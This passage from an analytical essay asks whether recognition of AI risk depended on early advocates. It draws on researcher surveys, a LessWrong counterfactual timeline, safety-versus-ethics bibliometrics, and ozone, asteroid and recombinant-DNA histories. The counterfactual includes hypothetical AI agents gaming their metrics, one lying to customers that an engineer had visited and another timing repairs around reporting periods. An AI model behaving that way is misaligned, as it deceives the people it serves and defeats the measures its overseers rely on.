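Expected dates changed most between the summer before ChatGPT and the autumn after it, moving twelve years closer. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. It would have fallen to 37 years by then even if nobody had revised the date.

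The risk estimate, by contrast, did not change. In 2016, when most AI researchers still treated the subject as a fringe concern, the median respondent already gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In October 2023, after both public texts and Hinton's resignation, the median answer to the same question was still 5%. Hinton fits this pattern, since he already doubted in 2015 that people could control AI and later changed only his estimate of when advanced AI would arrive.

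If the typical private estimate stayed the same while many more researchers gave public warnings, then researchers probably became more willing to speak, though the surveys did not measure this. An outcome with a 5% chance is more urgent if it could come in twenty-four years instead of forty-five, and it is easier to discuss publicly after Hinton has done so.

The median risk estimate did rise in the next fourteen months, from 5% to 10%, but concern may not have doubled. Respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump when only a few people change their answers. AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question in 2024 and found that 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median had only just reached 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.2%, because about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

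The last column comes closest to measuring recognition. Support for more safety research rose by twenty percentage points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, and by only three in the next two and a half years, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT. Krueger likewise remembers his colleagues beginning to accept alignment as a technical problem in about 2020. But this timing doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because both the systems and the advocates' organizations grew quickly between 2016 and 2022.

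### How far can we trust the surveys?

AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of 15% in 2023. For the 2024 round, the project wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 answers, or 10%. It analyzed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. In a comment on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey.

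AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several replies. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left at the questions about extinction. The project also paid respondents, which gave people a reason to take part even if the subject did not interest them. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is a rough upper limit on the share who could have been AI safety specialists.

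These replies make a large bias less likely but can't exclude one. In the worst case, every researcher who ignored the 2023 survey would have given a chance below 5%. The roughly half of respondents who gave 5% or more would then make up only about 7% of those invited. Their opinion would no longer be typical of the field, but more than 1,300 published AI researchers would still hold it, many times the number who worked on AI safety when Bostrom wrote his book.

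Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different criticism, that the survey's framing of its questions encouraged the idea of extinction. This criticism has some merit, because a person who has never considered a danger may write down 5% out of politeness. The answers about dates show how much wording can matter. In 2024, when AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. These two dates are hard to reconcile. But the dates for automating every occupation also moved closer, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023, so the direction of change doesn't depend on which question we use.

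AI Impacts also changed whom it invited. It drew on two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and on six conferences and journals afterwards, so part of the twelve-year shift in 2023 could come from asking different researchers. Portfolio notes that the surveys probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research. Those people have seen the most capable systems, and nobody knows how their answers would have changed the results.

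Researchers give very different answers when asked to name their own worries. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, with a response rate of 4%, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. In the 2024 survey by AI Impacts, 83% thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI making false information easier to spread, while 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. These results are compatible with the 10% median, because researchers can think that a catastrophe is a real possibility and still worry more about fake videos, which they have already seen. But the results suggest that most of the profession would not have made extinction the central issue if someone else hadn't asked about it.

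The surveys also give some indication of how people who had never met the argument would respond to it. In 2023 AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The example given for "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this". Across both groups, the median chance of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so specialists and enthusiasts were not responsible for the headline figure. However, these people were responding to a danger that AI Impacts had described to them. They didn't dismiss it, but we don't know whether they would ever have thought of it themselves. The project also began within the advocates' circle, since Grace started it with support from MIRI.

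### How much should the newcomers change our minds?

A calculation with invented probabilities shows why prior exposure matters so much. Call A the claim that recognition was coming anyway, meaning that it would have arrived by about 2023 without the early advocates. Suppose we begin by giving A a probability of 50%. Then we learn N, that prominent newcomers have spoken out. If newcomers are 80% likely when A is true and 20% likely when it is false, Bayes' rule gives:

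P(A given N) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

The newcomers would then be strong evidence of inevitability. But the figure of 20% assumes that outsiders would rarely have joined in if recognition had depended on the advocates. In the actual past, the advocates had been spreading their arguments for about twenty years. If recognition did depend on them, we would expect their books and letters to have prepared some outsiders to become alarmed when better systems arrived. Suppose that this makes newcomers 60% likely even when A is false:

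P(A given N) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%

The same event now raises the probability by 7 percentage points instead of 30, even if GPT-4 changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds for the reasons they give. Their change of mind is poor evidence about what they would have concluded if nobody had told them about the risk beforehand.

Ten newcomers may be little stronger evidence than one, because they used the same systems, knew many of the same arguments and watched one another. Bengio cites Hinton's talk in Cambridge, and many people who signed in May had seen both men speak out first. If each of the ten were a separate piece of evidence with this strength, the probability would rise to about 95%, but they were not separate.

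One well-documented newcomer who had not already heard the argument could be stronger evidence than all ten together. Suppose there was a 30% chance of finding such a person if recognition was coming anyway and a 5% chance if it was not. Finding one would raise the probability of A from 50% to 86%. Failing to find one would lower it only to 42%, and even that is probably too low, because if nearly every expert had heard the argument by 2023, we would not expect to find such a newcomer whichever claim was true.

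The newcomers' accounts are much better evidence about what triggered their change than about where their ideas would have come from without the advocates. Bengio and Hinton had known of the danger for years without changing course, and both name the new systems when they explain why they finally did. This is what the argument from rising capabilities predicts. Hinton could have supplied some of the ideas himself, while Bengio took more from Russell and from the safety literature he read in 2023.

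The newcomers depended even more on other people for organization. Hinton could resign and give interviews without help, but someone also had to draft a letter within days of GPT-4's release, reduce the worry to one sentence that rival company heads would sign, and collect hundreds of names. Neither Hinton nor Bengio had built an organization like the Future of Life Institute, which had been writing open letters since 2015, or the Center for AI Safety, which already had staff and money.

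## Without the early advocates, would recognition have come later or in another form?

When Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, there were already organizations that could collect signatures and a literature for Bengio to read. The most detailed attempt to imagine how AI would have developed without them is *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, posted on LessWrong on 5 October 2025 by Davidmanheim, who writes there regularly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) Davidmanheim was answering people who blame Yudkowsky and effective altruism for speeding up AI. He thinks they imagine a slower version of the actual world, in which AI companies still care about safety, whereas in his story that concern disappears along with the advocates.

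### A quiet route to 2028

In the story, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Altman or DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Hinton and Russell never worry about AI, and everyone treats AGI as science fiction about the far future. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. AlexNet still appears, and the transformer still comes out of work on translation, but companies take years longer to buy the hardware for large neural networks. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies do most of the work on AI.

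In 2021 cloud companies start selling access to "Language Parroting Systems" as routinely as they would a new type of storage. They rarely train these systems on human preferences, because that is expensive and customers can block offensive words themselves. The largest models don't use as much computing power as the model behind the first ChatGPT until 2025. By then they are answering customers' complaints and writing procurement emails, and the public thinks of them as office software.

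The systems also fail. A telecom company rewards its customer-service agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. A hospital agent meant to reduce nurses' questions writes discharge plans in jargon, which the nurses copy without fully understanding. Some patients die, though not in an obvious way, and the hospitals introduce a standard template. In a warehouse, an agent puts off repairing robots until just after each reporting period ends.

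Nobody in the story treats these failures as warnings. Software companies add monitoring screens and advertise "variance control", and regulators require human review in a few narrow cases. Somebody eventually publishes a list of specification gaming examples like the one Krakovna and her colleagues compiled at DeepMind, but engineers use it as a list of bugs to fix.

Meanwhile advanced chips become plentiful. Companies spend billions on much larger models and use them internally, so outsiders think progress has stopped. By 2028 AI has mostly caught up with the progress described in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of extremely fast development. AI runs much of the world's logistics and finance, and safety finally looks urgent, probably too late. In this history, recognition comes five years later than it actually did, through engineers and risk committees who first see AI risk as a problem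 of unreliable software.

### How different would 2025 have been?

Davidmanheim says that none of this is evidence, and one reader found it implausible. The reader thought a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or a direct replacement would look much more like the actual one, at least by 2025, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind. Ambitious ideas about AI were already widespread. Introductory philosophy courses discussed thinking machines, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event, and Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would overtake people. Anyone who improved neural networks would soon have tried to build a better chatbot. Yudkowsky helped founders meet investors, but many people were looking for such opportunities and would have found them a little later.

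Davidmanheim replied that this treats technology as predetermined. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. As examples of technologies that stalled, he cited solar and nuclear power, which he said people abandoned for a couple of decades when the excitement faded. He also argued that founders have a lasting effect on their companies, and that companies that began with a concern for safety behave very differently from the rest. We can't assume that without those founders, technologists would have paid attention to risk by default or accepted ideas that took a decade of debate to develop.

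Events in 2023 give his point about founders some support. The leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies missing from his story, all signed the statement on extinction, while LeCun worked for Meta. But people who were already worried chose to found or join those three companies, so the comparison can't show how much the companies changed anyone's opinions.

His point about technology is weaker. Companies wanted better translation, search and customer service whatever they thought about AGI, and even in his scenario they build models the size of GPT-4 by 2026, only three years later than they actually did.

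The two readers disagree more about technology than about recognition. The one who thought AI in 2025 would have been at most a year behind without the advocates also expected less attention to catastrophe, less worry about losing control of AI, and less work on alignment.

Nobody has measured how much the advocates sped up AI, and guesses vary widely. In another LessWrong discussion, someone was surprised to see an estimate of about five years because they had thought people meant ten to forty. Without the advocates, a system like ChatGPT would have arrived in the spring of 2023 if the true figure is six months, or in 2062 if it is forty years.

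Another reader suggested that harm to users might have raised the alarm instead. The makers of Replika, an AI companion, might have rediscovered large language models, and some users might have killed themselves. Politicians would then have asked how to give chatbots human values. Davidmanheim replied that Replika's early design did not scale well, and that its makers soon replaced it with one based on GPT-2, an OpenAI model. The reader later gave up the idea because, in reality, there had been little effort to deal with Meta's badly behaved chatbots.

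### What the story assumes

The story changes too many things at once to show what the early advocates contributed. It removes Yudkowsky's conversations, but it also has Russell never worrying and Hinton staying calm, which the first change doesn't explain. Russell had asked about the consequences of success in his textbook before Yudkowsky founded his institute, and much of Hinton's later argument came from his own engineering. Russell and Hinton are also two of the people most likely to have raised the alarm in the advocates' place. Because the story assumes they wouldn't have, it can't show whether the advocates were replaceable.

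It also keeps language models in back offices. Yet hobbyists in the story have free models to experiment with, and in the actual world Replika already offered conversation with a machine. Somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot well before 2028. Once millions of people were talking to it, journalists would have asked whether such machines could take over, if only because the idea was familiar from so many films.

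The story's sudden ending depends on an accident unrelated to the early advocates. ASML, a Dutch company, has a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, it licenses its technology to other companies during the pandemic, partly under pressure from European regulators, and chips later become plentiful as a result. Without the licences, AI might have kept improving slowly, and people would have had more time to notice a pattern in the failures.

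Davidmanheim argues that people call model failures "alignment" problems only because some language model designers took AGI seriously. Otherwise, engineers would have seen them as error rates to reduce and missing tests to write. This is the most believable part of his story, since real engineers treated specification gaming in much the same way for about twenty years. Even so, a few laboratories in the story start funding research on systems' objectives in 2026, because misbehaving models cost them money. Laboratories could therefore get partway to alignment research without anyone mentioning superintelligence.

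### A smaller change

Suppose instead that in July 2000 Brian and Sabine Atkins had decided not to found an institute with Yudkowsky, and everything else about that summer had stayed the same. This could easily have happened, and we can trace some of the consequences in the records.

Yudkowsky could still have written about AI, since he needed only a website. But according to MIRI, he came to see alignment as a problem while his institute was supposed to be building a smarter-than-human AI. Without that project, he might have turned to the dangers of AI later or not at all. Thiel would have had no institute to support in 2005, and people who shared Yudkowsky's worry would have had nowhere to work on it full time.

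Bostrom's institute at Oxford would very probably have opened in 2005 anyway, with James Martin's money, but AI was not central to its work until about 2011. Unless someone else had founded an organization to work on AI risk, serious organized work on it would have begun about ten years later than it did.

The next few events are harder to judge. Omohundro would probably still have published his argument about AI drives in 2008, because it was largely his own. The 2009 panel might not have met, because Horvitz called it partly in response to outsiders, including some from Yudkowsky's circle. But recognition might not have come any later without the panel.

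The early advocates' influence on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is too unclear to trace. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularizing concern about misaligned AI. One of Yudkowsky's defenders on the same forum goes further and calls Bostrom's book "Eliezer with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added". That is unfair to Bostrom, who came to the subject independently and made the argument more rigorous and more general. But Yudkowsky helped build the case for worrying about AI, and without his work Bostrom might have finished his survey of existential risks instead of expanding its chapter on AI.

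What would have happened after 2014 depends on whether that book would still have been written. If so, Musk could still have recommended it, and Tegmark could still have invited researchers to Puerto Rico. If not, we would have to guess whether Altman would have founded OpenAI, whether Russell would have written *Human Compatible*, and what Bengio would have read in 2023. The evidence supports a delay of up to ten years in organized work, but we can't estimate from it how long governments would have been delayed.

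Without the early advocates, the effective altruism movement could still have caught up quickly in some ways. One member argues that even if the movement had ignored AI and never encountered LessWrong or Bostrom, by 2025 its members would have noticed how fast AI was growing, because "anybody capable of reading graphs can see that". This is plausible, and it would have brought in donors. But someone who sees from a graph that AI will matter may conclude that society should build it faster. The same member thinks that without those influences the movement might have had a stronger faction in favor of accelerating AI, or might have been more uneasy about its closeness to AI companies.

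### Four descriptions of one failure

Nothing about a misbehaving AI system forces people to think of superintelligence. The telecom agent in the story, which lied to customers in order to close their complaints, could be described in at least four ways:

| Framing | What went wrong | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence and alignment | The agent pursued the company's measure instead of its intention, and a more capable agent could do so with far worse results | Research on goals and oversight before anyone builds stronger systems |
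| Engineering reliability | The company chose a poor measure and tested the agent too little | A better measure, more tests and closer monitoring |
| Misuse | Nothing, since nobody attacked the system or used it for a crime | None |
| Social harm | A company deceived its customers and gave them no way to object | A right to speak to a person, and penalties for the company |

Three of these descriptions are true, but they lead to different laws and involve different experts. Only the first leads people to ask what would happen if the agent were much more capable.

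Without the advocates, companies would probably have treated AI risk first as a reliability problem, because failures cost money and engineers already have procedures for dealing with them. One LessWrong reader suspects that AI safety would have been limited to product safety, and that everyone would have been satisfied with systems that obeyed their instructions until one became powerful enough to stop obeying.

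Governments might have started with misuse, because they have long experience of crime and terrorism. Bengio's essay is a small piece of evidence for this, since misuse came well before loss of control among his reasons for signing the pause letter.

The social-harm framing is the least speculative alternative because it already exists and owes little to the early advocates. Researchers in AI ethics study discrimination, surveillance and the loss of accountability when companies and governments use AI. Their field draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and its two main conferences began in 2018, well before ChatGPT. UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, has issued recommendations on AI ethics that address fairness but not long-term catastrophic risks. So an international body can take other dangers of AI seriously without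 recognizing AI risk. If every government had stopped there, AI risk would have gone unrecognized rather than being recognized in another form.

The superintelligence framing would have survived, because the writings of Turing, Wiener and Good were still available. Davidmanheim thinks that without decades of discussion it would have remained a theme of science fiction, like making Mars habitable. The comparison seems unfair, because machines now converse fluently, while a habitable Mars is as far out of reach as ever. Some people would surely have connected those machines with the old stories. It is less certain that they would have had a technical problem for researchers to work on, rather than just a general fear.

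### Two fields for one technology

AI safety and AI ethics study many of the same systems, so they offer something close to a real-world comparison of framings. Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two fields are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a 2026 conference paper. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

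Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and only 609 (9.5%) were mixed. They scored authors in the same way and linked those who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people from the same field. A chain of at most five links connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

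The division is real, but probably less sharp than 83.1% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller describe the links as joining people who work exclusively on one subject, but they must have assigned many mixed authors to one field. Otherwise there could be no links between the fields, because a joint paper appears in both authors' records, so one can't be purely safety and the other purely ethics. Their published percentages also imply that about 51% of the links would have stayed within one field even if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

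The method is also partly circular. An author's label comes from the same papers that create the author's links, so co-authors are likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their results against networks in which they shuffled the labels or rewired the links. Both procedures also remove this built-in similarity, so neither can correct for it.

The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between AI safety and AI ethics research, which is why the connection has been called fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with a quarrel between the fields.

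Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found more common ground when they looked at what the papers were about. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and one of the two researchers sorted every paper by the risks it addressed. Both fields worked on malicious use, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do. Ethics researchers were almost alone in studying automated management at work and people's inability to appeal against automated decisions, and safety researchers were almost alone in studying self-improving systems and outsiders who tamper with a system's rewards.

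Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two fields had grown more similar, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change by making all scientific prose more alike. Even so, researchers who seldom write together may be studying increasingly similar problems.

AI safety and AI ethics define the dangers of the same technology differently, so capable AI does not by itself determine what form concern takes. This difference is much weaker evidence about what would have happened without the early advocates. Salganik and his colleagues could compare eight separate music markets, but AI has only one history, and the two fields have influenced each other throughout it. Early advocates helped create AI safety, and some ethics researchers have defined their priorities partly by opposing it. Without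 AI safety to oppose, AI ethics might have remained as it is or expanded to include loss of control. The network data also begin in 2020, when the division between the fields already existed, so they cannot show how it arose.

### Did the advocates' framing help?

Critics say that the early advocates' framing drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. The critics reason that talent, money and public attention are limited, so ministers who spend time on extinction have less time for biased algorithms. The people those algorithms harm, many of them from marginalized groups, then have to wait for justice until somebody solves a speculative problem.

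In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a related criticism without dismissing catastrophic risk. They propose that research belongs to AI safety whenever it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would accept that definition if asked, but in practice often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. This boundary affects whom governments regard as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits, and they expect this to prevent more harm than a field that specializes in catastrophes would.

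Defenders answer that without a narrow framing, nobody would have worked on the problem at all. A loss of control that hasn't happened yet has no victims to campaign about it, and no company loses money from it. A definition covering every harm from AI might have left loss of control near the bottom of a long list, especially as so few of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey named existential risk as their main concern. The framing also gave computer scientists a problem they could work on. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument" against AI ethics, that demands for justice or inclusion can be too general for an engineer who has to train a model. Making a system pursue what its designers intended is hard, but researchers can at least run experiments on it.

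The distraction argument assumes that the attention and money would otherwise have gone to present harms. This is doubtful for Musk's $10 million, because he gave it out of worry about advanced AI and might otherwise have spent it on rockets. It is more convincing for political and media attention, since ministers and newspapers would have dealt with AI in some form in 2023 anyway. The roughly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers suggest that neither field has crowded out the other in research. But Roytburg and Miller chose which conferences to count and left out preprints, where much safety work appears, and the number of papers is weak evidence of influence on governments.

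Members of the advocates' community also disagree about its effects. One argues that Yudkowsky and the other advocates did the most good by tying AI safety to rationalism, a movement devoted to careful reasoning. In this member's view, people would have taken up AI safety anyway, but without rationalism they would have repeated whatever spread easily, avoided offending their allies and panicked. Other members were less sure. One pointed out that subcultures commonly think of themselves as unusually virtuous. Another suggested that the movement mostly attracted people who already reasoned carefully, and a third thought the description of people without rationalism fitted colleagues who now work for AI companies.

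One reader who used to agree with Yudkowsky and Bostrom now says that many alignment ideas from before the first ChatGPT were wrong or irrelevant enough to do more harm than good, because they relied on analogies when there was no data. Another worry is that language models have learned from the advocates' writing to expect conflict with people. A skeptic replied that any AI able to wipe out humanity would work out that somebody might unplug it, whatever it had read.

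## How were other technological and natural dangers recognized?

Davidmanheim had to invent the engineers and regulators in his story, but there are good records of how real ones responded to other dangers. Three examples are the loss of ozone from the upper atmosphere, asteroid impacts, and experiments that join genes from different organisms. For each, we can ask who first raised the danger, what evidence they had, what made other people take notice, and what would probably have happened without them.

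### A theory about spray cans

Ozone, a form of oxygen found mostly high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock sailed to Antarctica with a very sensitive detector and found a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, in every air sample he took. Manufacturers used these artificial gases in spray cans and refrigerators. The amount in the air roughly matched the total ever produced, so hardly any seemed to be disappearing.

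In his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), the American chemist Rowland recalled that he began with a scientific question about where the gas would end up. In 1973 he added this question to his research on radioactive substances, and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, chose it from several projects. Neither had much experience in atmospheric chemistry.

They worked out that nothing near the ground destroys CFCs, which therefore drift upwards. At a height of about 25 to 30 kilometers, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

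Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged by the reaction and can destroy more ozone. Rowland estimated that each atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules, and about a million tons of CFCs were entering the air each year. When he and Molina published the theory in 1974, nobody had measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. Instruments on balloons detected CFCs there the following year, in the amounts the two chemists had calculated.

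Without Rowland and Molina, somebody else would very probably have connected chlorine with Lovelock's measurements within a few years. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had discovered the same chain of reactions earlier in 1973, while thinking about volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. According to the European Space Agency's profile *Paul J. Crutzen The engineer and the ozone hole*, Crutzen, who had already shown that nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone, was looking into chlorine compounds when Rowland and Molina's draft reached him.

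The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. Concern then faded as newer calculations suggested that ozone losses would be small.

### The hole that nobody predicted

Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 and had to check a backlog of handwritten ozone readings from its Halley station. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by Britain's research funding agency, UKRI, the survey was planning an open day at a time when people worried that spray cans and the supersonic airliner Concorde might damage the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely, so he compared recent readings with those from a decade earlier, expecting to reassure people by showing that they matched.

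Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, each equivalent to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimeter thick. In the 1960s, the average over Halley in October, which is spring in Antarctica, was 300 to 320 units. By 1984 it was below 200.

His boss, Joseph Farman, suspected the instruments at first. In *Interview of Joseph Farman* (Norton 1999), he said he had not specifically looked for a decline after Rowland and Molina published their theory, partly because scientists thought high latitudes were the last place to expect one. Molina told the Academy of Achievement, an American educational foundation, that he and Rowland had not predicted losses over Antarctica in particular. The paper that announced the discovery, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin 1985), begins by criticizing the use of atmospheric models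 for 30° north as estimates for the whole world.

NASA had nearly found the hole too. Its software flagged satellite readings below 180 units as suspect, and its scientists noticed the flagged readings in 1984, according to the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017). His *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* corrects the common story that a computer threw the discovery away. The scientists compared the readings with the only Antarctic measurements then publicly available in real time, from the South Pole. Those showed a normal 300 units, but only because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. By December the team was confident enough to submit a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman's paper came out first, in May. A Japanese station had also recorded low values in 1982.

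Without the British discovery, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, would have come five to ten years later, the consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2015, according to UKRI. *30 years of healing the ozone layer* (2017) instead describes the estimate as a delay to the discovery itself. It also says that the Natural Environment Research Council commissioned the analysis, and the council had an interest in a large number because it had funded the discovery. Schmidt thinks one of the other groups would have reported the hole soon enough, with much the same effect on the treaty. Since NASA had already written its summary, a five-year delay in the discovery seems too long to me, and a delay of several months is easier to believe.

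### Would the hole have led to chlorine without the theory?

Farman blamed CFCs for the ozone loss partly by elimination. Winds and temperatures over Halley had not changed enough to explain it, and the only relevant change he could see was the rise in CFCs. ICI, a British CFC manufacturer, saw his paper before publication and objected to this part as bad science. Farman told Norton that he agreed it was bad science but kept it in because he believed it.

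He could make this guess because Rowland and Molina had already identified a possible cause. Other scientists proposed natural changes in air movements or in the chemistry of nitrogen compounds. The 1974 theory could not explain the hole without revision. Its second step needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower polar stratosphere, where most of the ozone was disappearing. In 1986, Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of clouds that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. When sunlight returns in spring, it releases the chlorine in a form that destroys ozone.

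Research flights from Chile in 1987 provided the best test of the chlorine explanation. On 23 August the aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) over Antarctica but hardly any ozone loss, because the sun had only just returned. By 16 September about two-thirds of the ozone there was gone, and ozone was lowest exactly where chlorine monoxide was highest, which ruled out the main rival explanations.

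Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that same day, before anyone could have shown them the decisive measurements. They agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The Nobel committee's *Press release* on the 1995 chemistry prize says the negotiations had no real urgency until the ozone hole appeared. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the treaty rested on the general theory, since scientists were still arguing about Antarctica.

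On either account, the theory had to come first. Without it, chemists would probably still have identified chlorine as the cause, because the hole kept growing and the gas Lovelock had measured kept accumulating. But the work that began in 1973 would have had to begin in 1985, and I find it hard to imagine a treaty two years later. The theory also contributed slightly to the discovery of the hole, since it was one source of the public worry that Shanklin wanted to calm.

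Something similar happened to Krueger's colleagues, who had heard his argument years before language models made it seem urgent. In both cases, an old explanation was already available when surprising evidence arrived. The ozone case also gives a reason to think that others would eventually have found the explanation without the people who first proposed it, though too late for the decision that was actually made.

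### Looking for a clock and finding an asteroid

In the 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay near Gubbio, Italy, had taken to form. The layer dates from when the dinosaurs died out. His father Luis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. Meteorite dust falls at a fairly steady rate, so more iridium would mean the clay had taken longer to form.

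The nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found far too much iridium for this to work. The level was about 30 times background in Italy and about 160 times background in a layer of the same age in Denmark. The four considered whether an exploding star had produced the iridium, but such an explosion should also have left a particular form of plutonium, which they did not find. In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (1980), they concluded that an asteroid about ten kilometers across had struck the Earth and raised enough dust to block the sunlight for years.

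The Alvarez team weren't the first to suggest that an impact had caused extinctions. In 1973 Harold Urey, another Nobel Prize winner, had proposed in *Nature* that collisions with comets caused them, but few people followed it up. That same year Eugene Shoemaker, who had helped prove that an impact made Meteor Crater in Arizona, and the astronomer Eleanor Helin began searching for asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. So a few specialists already took impacts seriously. The Alvarez team added a measurement that other laboratories could repeat, and many did.

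Without the Berkeley team, the discovery would probably have come later, but not much later. The Dutch geologist Jan Smit was studying the same boundary in Spain and published an iridium finding of his own in 1980, although he had already heard about the Berkeley result. Geologists working for Mexico's oil company had also noticed a huge buried circular structure in Yucatán by the end of the 1970s, and other scientists identified it as the impact crater in 1991.

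Evidence about the distant past did not immediately lead to much protection. NASA held a workshop on the hazard in 1981, and another group proposed a network of search telescopes in 1992 at Congress's request, but little money followed. In March 1993, Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and David Levy discovered a comet that had broken into a string of pieces and was going to hit Jupiter.

Pieces of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter over six days in July 1994. They left dark marks, some as large as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That same week, a committee of the House of Representatives told NASA to plan a search for large asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects more than a kilometer across within ten years, and it reached that goal only slightly late.

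Someone else could easily have discovered the comet, because other observers had photographed it a few days earlier without realizing what it was. The timing of its collision with Jupiter was pure luck. Hardly anyone would have drawn a conclusion about the Earth's safety from a collision in 1894, and if the comet had been due in 2094, the surveys might not have started until something else prompted them. But by 1994 there was already a plan for the surveys, so Congress could easily act within the week.

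### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus causes tumors in some rodents, and the bacteria were a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York. One of the teachers, Robert Pollack, called Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg was annoyed at first, but after talking to colleagues he postponed the experiment.

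By June 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a simple way to join DNA from different sources and copy the result, known as recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Boyer described the method at a conference in New Hampshire, where the participants voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter about the possible hazards. A narrower majority voted to make the letter public. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the conference, published it in *Science* that September.

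Berg and ten others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, went further in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and joining bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. They had no evidence that anyone had been harmed, but they reasoned that such bacteria might spread and that nobody knew how dangerous they would be.

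As far as anyone knows, the world's biologists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed that work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. For some experiments they wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into official guidelines in 1976.

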